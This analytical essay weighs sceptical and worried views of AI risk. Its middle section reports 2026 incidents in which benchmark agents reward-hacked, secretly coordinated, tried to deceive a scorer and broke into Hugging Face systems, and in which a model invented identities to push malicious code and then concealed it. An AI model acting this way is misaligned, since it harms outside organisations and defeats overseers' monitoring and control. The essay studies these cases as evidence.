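History could still help if it showed how often warnings turn out to be right, but a collection of false warnings can't show that. If 20 of 100 warnings came true, an archive of the false ones would have 80 entries, and its readers couldn't tell whether the number of true ones was 20 or 200. Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted that a technology would do harm, and if so, where in the archive those people are.

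Warnings about technology that proved correct are not hard to find. In the 1920s the physician Alice Hamilton and the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead in petrol would poison the public, and it did so for decades. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Because governments restricted the gases and the layer is recovering, people could later mistake that warning for a false alarm.

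In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, Marcus similarly complains that Andreessen's later writing leaves out Chernobyl, the drug thalidomide and the threat of nuclear war. He adds that flying is extraordinarily safe because regulators insist that aircraft be airworthy. The people who once feared aeroplanes were partly right, and their fears helped produce the rules that made flying safe.

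Andreessen includes cars in his list of past panics, and road crashes now kill more than a million people a year. He could fairly answer that banning cars would still have been a mistake. History supports him on this, because people who fear a technology often overlook its benefits and underestimate how much safer engineers and governments can make it over time. But societies made cars safer by learning from crashes, and no one would be left to learn from an AI disaster that caused human extinction.

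That also limits what any record of past alarms could show. A list compiled by living people can't contain a correct prediction that everyone would die, however great the danger was. Most of the archive's entries are also the wrong comparison, because people who worried about novels, bicycles or the radio expected corrupted morals and ruined health, not human extinction.

Physicists faced such a question in 1942, when Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated how much energy the reaction would lose and concluded that it could not sustain itself. They learned that the alarm was false from this calculation, not from the fact that people had once been afraid of trains.

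Andreessen illustrates the first panic about AI with a link to an article about Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Wiener wrote in 1960 that if people use a machine they cannot interfere with once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Safety researchers make a similar argument today. Wiener was describing machines that did not yet exist, so the fact that nothing happened in the following decades is not evidence that he was wrong.

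### Jobs, crime and China

Andreessen's answers to the other fears are more conventional, and his economics is the most careful part of the essay. He accuses people who expect mass unemployment of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to share between people and machines. He argues that when machines make a product cheaper, customers spend what they save on other things, which creates work elsewhere. Workers with better tools also produce more in an hour, so employers compete to pay them more. By late 2019, he says, after two decades of warnings about outsourcing and robots, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever.

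Andreessen is right that the amount of work is not fixed, but that does not show that people will do the new work. If an AI system can do an hour of some job for one dollar, no employer has a reason to pay a person more than that for the same work. This would also apply to new jobs if AI could do them too. Andreessen considers this possibility and answers that the cycle would repeat, with prices falling towards zero. He may be right about the prices of things that machines make, but land would not become cheaper to produce, and someone with no wage would need another source of income to pay for it.

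On inequality, Andreessen cites Elon Musk's published plan for Tesla, which was to sell expensive sports cars first and use the money to develop cheaper ones. Selling to everyone made the cars affordable and, as Andreessen notes, made Musk the richest man in the world. The example supports Andreessen's claim that technology reaches ordinary people, but Musk's fortune makes it a poor example for showing that technology does not concentrate wealth.

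Andreessen proposes to counter misuse by enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence. Making biological weapons and hacking are already illegal, and he knows of no proposed misuse that isn't. Laws work less well against attackers who expect to die or who can't be identified, and prosecuting whoever started a pandemic would not stop it. His call for defensive AI is more promising, and many people who fear extinction from AI would support it.

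Andreessen thinks that banning AI is hopeless because it is made from "math and code", which he calls the easiest material in the world to come by. This was a good argument about models that anyone can download. It works poorly for the most advanced systems, because companies need huge numbers of specialised chips to train and run them. Those chips are scarce and expensive, so governments can restrict them much more easily than mathematics. By April 2026 Andreessen himself was discussing a coming shortage of computing power, according to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026).

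Andreessen believes AI does what its owners want, so he worries most about who owns it. He argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a way to control China's population and intends to spread this use of it abroad. In response, he borrows Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy: "We win, they lose."

Patel agreed that it would be bad for China to develop advanced AI first, but largely because he expected its government to neglect the problem of giving AI the right goals. An American company that neglected the problem in order to win would create the same danger. Patel may be wrong about China, since a government that wants AI to enforce its political line has a strong reason to make it obedient. Either way, a race helps only a side that can control the AI it builds. After hosting Kokotajlo and Erdil, Patel concluded, contrary to Andreessen, that the United States should stop antagonising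 China if superintelligence is going to require some kind of global treaty.

### The Manifesto and after

In October 2023 Andreessen went further in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", a long series of statements of belief. He wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, and he described deaths that AI could have prevented as a form of murder. He also listed ideas he considered enemies, starting with "existential risk" and followed by others including sustainability, tech ethics and risk management. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes the passage.

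Delay does cause deaths, so the claim about lives deserves an answer. If AI would bring forward a cure for a disease that kills a million people a year, a six-month pause would lead to half a million deaths. Supporters of the pause have to believe that it reduces the risk of something worse by enough to outweigh those deaths. With eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. With Ng's estimate of the risk, removing the danger altogether would save only 800, and the pause would cause far more deaths than it prevented. Andreessen's accusation therefore depends on the risk being negligible, which he had tried to establish with the argument about life.

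He seemed less committed to that argument by the time he wrote the Manifesto, where he compared AI to the philosopher's stone and wrote that engineers were "literally making sand think". Thinking is not the same as wanting, so this does not directly contradict the essay, but it fits poorly with the essay's comparison of AI to a toaster.

The Manifesto divided readers. In Faster, Please's *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, the interviewer wrote that he had yet to find a word in it that he disagreed with. Marcus thought it was declaration without reasoned argument. Axios cited the fraud trial of Sam Bankman-Fried, then under way, as an example of what happens when people ignore ethics and risk management for the sake of growth. Andreessen had also cited Bankman-Fried, as a wealthy donor to the AI risk "cult".

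Andreessen's view of China has not softened. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, he called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. By June 2026 he was advising the President as a member of the Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), and his firm had become influential in the fight over AI regulation. In that conversation, published the same month, he argued that the biggest barriers to progress are institutions and regulation (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026). A month earlier, in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), he had described AI as a layer of "cognitive augmentation" for people and predicted that its long-term effects would be overwhelmingly positive.

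Andreessen also made a different argument against the pessimists in the April 2026 interview that a16z published. He discussed recent breakthroughs in AI agents and self-improvement, and said that utopians and doomers are both too optimistic about the pace of change, because the world's eight billion people are messy and slow to adapt. This claim is more modest than the one about toasters, and better, because hospitals, schools and courts take years to adopt new tools and many forecasts of sudden transformation don't account for that.

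The argument from slow adoption works less well against the fear of a takeover. Slow adoption limits what AI can do with people's permission, but a system that was copying itself or breaking into computers would not need permission. The argument also has nothing to do with whether machines can have goals. Someone could accept all of it and still believe that the danger is real and will arrive a decade later than the pessimists expect.

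## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

In 2026, while companies were testing AI agents' hacking skills, the agents broke into the computers of several organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. The incidents test two of the sceptics' factual premises. One is Andreessen's claim that a machine has no aims because it is not alive. The other is Ng's 2023 claim that AI is already good at avoiding accidental harm, which he used to support the first of his three guesses.

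### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

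OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and bring back a secret code as proof. To measure the models' full ability, the company had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and a few on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

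OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, so they should not have been able to communicate. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, writes that the agents took only four hours to find a way to produce the secret codes without doing the tasks.

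The agents did not rely on this trick, because they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each code. Hundreds of agents therefore worked on ways to fool the scorer. Some thought that Hugging Face might hold records of other runs that would show how the scorer worked, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had never switched on the check they were worried about, so the trick would have earned them a pass.

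According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level control of one cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) adds that the agents reached five customer datasets, which appeared to be related to benchmarks. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered any software it shipped.

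### The test of Claude Mythos 5

Later that month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, asked seven models to find protected data on a simulated network. It deliberately gave them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

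| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. But AISI warned that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

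These samples are small. Even if the five other models each misbehaved in 5 percent of runs, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing no misconduct in 44 runs. The Mythos 5 runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Nine in 43 may therefore overstate how often the model would start misbehaving on its own.

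Researchers at AISI replayed the incident in simulated copies of the test to examine whether Mythos 5 could be defended on the grounds that it took everything for a simulation, as most of the original test was. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks (AISI, 2026). Models from other companies gave similar results.

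One weakness of the replays is that no real person was at risk, so a model that disbelieved what the researchers told it would have been right. Still, a belief that rests on bad reasons and reliably appears when it permits an attack is a poor safeguard. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model writes that it is in a simulation.

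Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If the models attacked less because they were aware of the test, the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

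### Whose aims the agents pursued

The agents at OpenAI kept changing their methods to reach the same result. When they could not solve a task, they looked for a way to cheat. When they predicted that the scorer would catch them cheating, they tried to deceive it, and when they lacked information about how the scorer worked, they searched for it on another company's servers. They had a goal in the same sense that a chess program has one, and they pursued it without being alive.

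Andreessen could reply that people supplied the goal when they told the agents to pass a test. But OpenAI wanted to measure how well the agents could exploit software, and a passing score obtained by cheating was useless for that. This is reward hacking, in which a system earns credit in a way its makers did not intend. OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training. One agent had copied a hidden reference answer into its submission and was rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely. In one of the training runs behind the prototype, agents probed off-limits systems more often as training went on.

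The agents also took on aims from one another. Wijk and colleagues found that some risked failing their own tasks, or deliberately ended their runs, so that other agents could learn how the scorer worked. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for this, and it did not raise the sacrificing agent's own score. So the claim that AI has no aims of its own is true only in the limited sense that people set the original task. The argument for existential risk is mostly about the further aims a system adopts while pursuing that task.

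### How good AI is at avoiding harm

Ng found it reassuring that AI systems know people want them to obey the law and do no harm. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the shared effort. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the message board took part. Their behaviour is an example of Carlsmith's earlier point that a system can know what people want without caring about it.

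The same figure counts against Ng's second guess, that other AI systems would notice a rogue and raise the alarm or stop it. Most of these agents ran on the same model and shared its faults, and they joined in. AI did better where people had assigned it to keep watch. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a monitoring system based on language models with first noticing the intrusion. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July, six days after the attack had ended.

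Ng could fairly object that the companies had removed some of the protection that customers get. After the incident, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Serious break-ins also seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models entered real systems after being told, wrongly, that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

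That total understates how common the behaviour is when agents have the opportunity, because only about 2 percent of the transcripts showed enough sign of internet access to be examined closely. The filters that AISI and OpenAI had switched off work outside the model, blocking dangerous requests and actions. Ng's argument was about the model's own restraint, which those filters do not provide. AISI had not forbidden its agents to deceive people, because until then it was not clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

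Some of the harm occurred outside hacking tests. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The evidence suggests that AI avoids accidental harm well in most everyday use, but much less well when an agent is stuck on a hard task with open access to the internet. Companies increasingly want agents to do long tasks of that kind without supervision.

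### The Batch and the narrow goal

Ng's newsletter, The Batch, concludes that the solution to these incidents is better software engineering and safety practices, not a pause in AI development. *Halloween 2026* (2026), an issue devoted to fears about AI, compares the rogue agents to zombies but says they were not conspiring against humanity, because their collective effort "served one narrow goal, which was to pass a test". It recommends isolated test environments, passwords that expire quickly and give limited access, and better monitoring. OpenAI says that monitors that read the models' reasoning would have flagged the attack more than a day in advance, but the company had not used them on these tests.

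The newsletter does not play down what happened. It says the agents knew the intrusion was unethical and went ahead anyway, and it also lists incidents involving models from Google and Meta.

Safety researchers see the narrowness of the goal differently, since their theory never required a broad one. The imaginary machine in Bostrom's example had the sole goal of making paper clips. He and others predicted that a capable system would go past known limits in pursuit of whatever it was doing, and AISI describes its own incident in nearly those terms. Nobody had instructed Mythos 5 to deceive. The deception was a by-product of the task, of a kind that AISI says was "largely theoretical" until recently. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as one of two faults in the company's models, and notes that the company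 had described both before. METR had also begun assessing the risk of rogue agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Instrumental convergence makes the more specific prediction that agents will gather resources, and some did. According to Greenblatt, the reasons agents gave for joining the attack included getting credentials and infrastructure that all the agents could share.

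But there is little sign that the agents wanted power for its own sake. Their activity at Hugging Face fell sharply once many of the runs had ended and the attack had produced nothing useful about the scorer. They also seldom tried to deceive people. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain faked records, but these were small tests of a method for misleading the automatic scorer. This behavior is consistent with the theory, which treats power as a means. An agent whose task will be over in a few days has little reason to keep it. A stronger test would need agents with goals that last for months. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether these agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

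The Batch is right that known defences would have prevented much of this, and the companies have since adopted several of them. Anthropic, for example, has cut its internal tests off from the live internet until it can rely on its monitoring. But OpenAI's own timeline shows how hard the work is. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents misusing an internal server, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of the server, and it shut the server down and made repairs. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way through.

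OpenAI now advises other organisations not to assume that any single control is fully robust. Better engineering is worth having whether or not anyone pauses AI development. Whether it will be enough depends on how capable the agents become, and the most useful evidence on that comes from METR.

### METR's judgement of the risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026).

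Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training methods. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

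So METR agreed with Ng that catastrophe was unlikely for the time being, but not because AI knows how people want it to behave. The summer's incidents fit METR's explanation. The agents could break into a well-defended company, but they depended on OpenAI's computers to keep running. Early on 12 July many runs ended at once, including those of every agent that investigators had identified as a central coordinator of the attack. A day later Hugging Face cut off the remaining access. To take over anything, an AI system would have to keep what it had gained after people noticed and tried to remove it, and these agents were nowhere near doing that.

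AI models' limited ability is only a temporary protection. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. If METR is also right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, Anthropic will have less time to improve its training and safeguards before they have to replace that protection.

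## Marcus's distinction between AI risk and AGI risk

Marcus argued in "AI risk ≠ AGI risk" that a machine doesn't need to be superintelligent to do great damage, and that even a fairly poor one can. The agents that attacked Hugging Face three years later were nowhere near superintelligent. He published the essay in March 2023, just before the pause letter became public. Hinton had begun to voice fears about machines that improve themselves beyond human control, and Marcus had repeated those fears on Twitter, so some readers wondered whether he had changed his mind about language models. He had not, and still called them an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI.

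### Power matters more than intelligence

Marcus pointed out that people who were not geniuses have caused all kinds of trouble throughout history because they had power. In principle, he wrote, "a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world". Power often depends on access, so he judged a system's danger by how many people used it and what it could access.

By both measures, language models were becoming more dangerous in early 2023, whether or not they were becoming more intelligent. They had done little harm while only researchers knew about them. Now criminals were interested, and companies were connecting them to the outside world. The startup Adept had just raised $350 million to let language models operate any software tool, even though the models often made things up.

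Marcus took most of his examples from crime. OpenAI had observed a model tricking a person into solving a captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. The European police agency Europol had just warned that language models let fraudsters write phishing messages faster, more convincingly and in much greater numbers. These messages trick people into giving away passwords or money. The models could also imitate a particular person's writing style, and terrorists could use them to learn about raising money or sharing files anonymously.

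Marcus then said that terrorism aided by language models, perhaps combined with mass propaganda, could lead to nuclear war or the deliberate spread of pathogens worse than Covid-19. Humanity might survive, but "many, many people could die". He said nobody had any idea how likely this was. He had mentioned 1 percent on Twitter, but only as a thought experiment.

This is the weakest part of the essay, because Marcus doesn't explain how propaganda would get anyone to launch a missile. In June 2023 he said he was not very concerned about extinction "because the scenarios are not that concrete" (Jammot, 2023, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*), but his own path to nuclear war was no more concrete.

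There is better evidence for Marcus's fear about pathogens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, states that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It is hard to tell, the report adds, how much practical obstacles such as obtaining materials still stand in the way.

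When a Google researcher asked Marcus where AI ranked among the world's dangers, he called the question a red herring. He wrote that doctors should still work on sepsis even though it kills fewer people than cancer, and that nobody should drop seat belt laws even though car accidents kill fewer than either. He also thought AI might make other dangers worse, including pandemics and rogue nuclear launches.

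### Why he signed the pause letter

A colleague asked Marcus whether the pause letter would create unjustified fears that AGI was imminent, but he signed it anyway. In Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the "information apocalypse" looms, expert says* (2023), he said that he had signed out of concern about misinformation and that he expected digital manipulation to make the 2024 election a "train wreck".

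Marcus had reservations about the text of the open letter, which he had not helped to write. He asked how anyone would know whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4 when OpenAI had not published details of how it built GPT-4. In *The Open Letter Controversy*, he agreed with critics that the letter was full of hype, but he still saw a real need to rein in the systems companies were already releasing.

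The letter's main demand, a halt to training more powerful systems, was a poor way to do that because fraudsters could have kept using GPT-4. The letter's requests for outside audits, new regulators and legal liability suited Marcus's worry much better. He seems to have signed mostly to support caution in general. "The letter isn't perfect, but the spirit is right," he told Reuters, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI researchers, executives call for pause on training new systems*.

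Marcus did not sign the extinction statement two months later, as CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reports. The statement was only about extinction, so someone who feared fraud and propaganda had less reason to sign it. The security expert Bruce Schneier did sign, and then wrote that he should learn not to join group statements. Like Marcus, he was thinking about what machines are connected to. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), Schneier explained that he worries about AI and robots because they act directly on the physical world and are open to "class breaks", in which one flaw lets an attacker into every system of the same type.

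In October 2026, after the New York Times reported on rogue agents at Anthropic, Marcus called for companies to withdraw AI agents with open-ended internet access until someone could fix them, "just like a car with defective brakes" (*We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, 2026). This recall fits his argument better than the pause did, because it would reduce what AI can reach without limiting how intelligent it becomes. That month he also warned that AI would cost lives, according to Moriarty (2026) in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

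### Four kinds of danger

Marcus distinguishes AI risk from AGI risk by how capable a system must be to cause a given harm. The size of the harm is a separate question, so either kind of risk can involve small or large harms.

| | Ordinary harm | Civilisation-wide harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI of limited ability could cause it | A fraudster uses a chatbot to write convincing emails and empties a pensioner's bank account | Terrorists use a language model to help them make and release a pathogen worse than Covid-19 |
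| Only general or superhuman AI could cause it | An insurance company dismisses its whole office staff because one system can learn any of their jobs | A superintelligence takes the world's resources to make paper clips |

AI risk, as Marcus uses the term, includes every row of the table. AGI risk is only the bottom row, and the risk from mediocre AI is the top row.

Marcus's distinction between AI risk and AGI risk differs from the more familiar one between near-term harms and existential risk. The familiar one covers the fraudster and the paper clip machine but leaves out the terrorists, who are Marcus's worst fear. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he recalls that in May 2025 he thought catastrophe was likely but extinction "vanishingly unlikely". Ng had used almost the same words about extinction without expecting a catastrophe. So two people can agree that the risk of extinction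 is overhyped and still differ enormously in how much they fear AI.

The columns differ in degree, since the dismissed insurance staff would be part of a civilisation-wide problem if every company made similar dismissals. A civilisation-wide harm is also not necessarily existential. If a pathogen killed a billion people, seven billion would be left and civilisation might recover.

### Could limited AI cause an existential catastrophe?

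Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks it could. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI might ruin humanity's future. In a "decisive" catastrophe, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence does all the damage. In an "accumulative" one, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years, until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Climate change similarly results from many emissions that are trivial individually but not in total.

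Her example is set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent of people control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots spread, and distrust hinders every attempt to restore order. Governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

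Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and that Covid-19 grew from a local outbreak into a global emergency. This shows that crises now spread quickly, but her argument also depends on recovery being impossible. Covid-19 is poor evidence for that, since most economies recovered within a few years, and her scenario doesn't explain why the survivors of its wars could not rebuild.

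She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She sees the complexity as an advantage because it leads researchers to look for early warning signs and critical thresholds. But she leaves it to others to locate the thresholds, and without them researchers could not tell a society on the verge of collapse from one in a temporary decline. Andreessen asked people who fear superintelligence how they would know that they were entering a danger zone, and she would find that question just as hard to answer.

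The AI in her story is also less limited than it first appears. AI systems handle their own maintenance, optimisation and even creative development, so few new jobs appear. By many definitions, such systems would be close to AGI. Still, the collapse doesn't require a machine that seeks power, so it could happen even if Andreessen and LeCun are right that machines won't seek it.

Kasirzadeh thinks decisive and accumulative risks need different kinds of oversight. She suggests central control of advanced AI for decisive risks, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she wants many separate bodies to watch their own sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system.

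### Dividing the dangers by time, cause or law

Before 2023, researchers usually divided AI risks by time. One group worked on immediate problems such as privacy and biased algorithms, and the other on distant ones such as superhuman AI. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called this split a mistake. They argued that policies and collaborations for today's problems could affect how the long-term ones turn out, and that people working on immediate problems could learn from the other group's forecasting and contingency planning.

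Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mixed up four questions about how advanced the AI is, when its effects arrive, how certain they are and how extreme they are. In 2017, Miles Brundage, who later made the bet with Marcus, had defined near-term issues as those society was "grappling with today" and long-term issues as those that arise only, or much more, with far more advanced AI. A harm that present systems will cause in twenty years fits neither definition. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers were neglecting such harms, and gave the example of current algorithms irreversibly worsening inequality.

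They also noticed that Ng's remark about Mars is partly about certainty. Someone could just as reasonably doubt that anyone knows enough to do useful work on a danger due next year as on a distant one.

Marcus's distinction is clearer than the one between near-term and long-term risk because it depends mainly on one of the four questions, how advanced the AI is. But he also referred to time, writing that he was worried about mediocre AI "in the near term" and was not worried "immediately" about AGI. If AGI arrived in 2028, the danger from it would be near-term but would still count as AGI risk.

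Bengio and colleagues sort the dangers by how they come about:

- **Malicious use:** crime with AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions:** unreliable systems and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks:** effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices.

Bengio's classification puts both a criminal's use of the captcha trick and an engineered pathogen under malicious use, though one is a nuisance and the other could kill millions. Its malfunctions category includes both a chatbot that gives bad advice and a machine that nobody can bring back under control. Marcus would put the chatbot and the machine in different categories. His classification helps in judging how soon to worry, while Bengio's is more useful for choosing a remedy, because malicious use requires catching criminals and a malfunction requires repairing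 the system.

The review covers evidence published before December 2025 and concludes that systems at the time could not cause a loss of control with no clear way back. The break-ins of the following summer don't overturn that conclusion, since people cut the agents off. But Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the review, told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, February 2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Some leading models had begun to deceive, cheat and show awareness of their own situation.

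European law groups nearly all of these risks together. *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, describes the "systemic risks" of general-purpose models. It lists intentional misuse alongside "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", as well as help with weapons, hacking, models that copy themselves, harmful bias, disinformation and threats to privacy. It also lists a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, which is large but far short of the end of civilisation.

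The recital also treats systemic risk as growing with a model's capabilities and reach, and it mentions autonomy and access to tools as factors. Lawmakers therefore did not have to choose between the reach and access that Marcus had stressed in his essay and the capability that Hinton feared.

The recital covers risks as different as bias and self-copying, but gives a company with a limited safety budget no guidance on how to weigh one against the other. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act builds the uncertainty about these models into the law, as a flexible and unclear legal category, rather than resolving it. The word "systemic" is also unsettled. Bengio and colleagues use it for the effects of many people using AI across society, while in the Act it means large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

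### Expert hackers that fail at ordinary jobs

The systems of 2026 are hard to place in Marcus's scheme because they hack too well to be called "mediocre" but fail at too many other tasks to be called "general". Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of leading AI systems "jagged". In one competition an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software, yet leading systems had trouble counting the objects in a picture or recovering from basic errors during long tasks. Since then agents have broken into a well-defended company, but AI still fails at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

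Marcus's distinction still holds if it depends on what the harm requires, not on how capable the machine is. Breaking into a server takes skill at hacking but not the ability to do an accountant's job. The break-ins therefore belong in the top row, with the dangers that don't require AGI, however impressive the hacking was.

Marcus's claim that power matters more than intelligence needs more revision. In his example, somebody has foolishly given the idiot the nuclear codes. This fits the British test of Mythos 5, in which the evaluators deliberately connected the agents to the internet. But nobody gave OpenAI's agents access to Hugging Face's servers. They gained it through their own skill, so their intelligence was a source of power. Recalling agents with internet access would have helped only if the remaining agents had stayed isolated, and OpenAI had meant to isolate the ones that got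 into Hugging Face's servers.

Unreliability also affects the two kinds of danger differently. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that the gap between what AI agents can do and how reliably they do it currently protects people from a takeover. Simple arithmetic supports this. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, a 500-step plan that any single mistake would ruin succeeds about 0.7 percent of the time (0.99<sup>500</sup>). Fraud, however, can work even with a high failure rate. If only 1 percent of 10,000 phishing emails succeed, the fraudster still has 100 victims.

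This protection could disappear quickly as agents become more reliable. If the agent gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time, the same plan works about 61 percent of the time. Using many agents can also make up for unreliability. If 700 agents independently try a plan that works 0.7 percent of the time, there is about a 99 percent chance that at least one will succeed. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, though they shared information and were far from independent. Using many agents would help less with a takeover, because the early failures would probably alert people.

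This creates a problem for dealing with the top row first. Companies have strong reasons to make their agents more reliable, which would make customers safer from mistakes. But greater reliability would also make an agent with the wrong goal better at carrying out long plans. Skorburg expects the gap to close, though a takeover isn't his main worry. He thinks people will make AI reliable by rebuilding their work around what it can do, and that this will cause a slower kind of harm. Waymo's driverless taxis became reliable by starting on the simple, sunny roads of suburban Phoenix, but language-model agents have had no such restricted start.

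### One cause or two?

Marcus himself gave a reason not to separate the two risks too sharply. "The real issue is control," he wrote in the March 2023 essay. He did not know when machines would improve themselves, but argued that people already had little control over existing AI. He added that later systems might be even harder to control, and agreed with Hinton that it was reasonable to start worrying.

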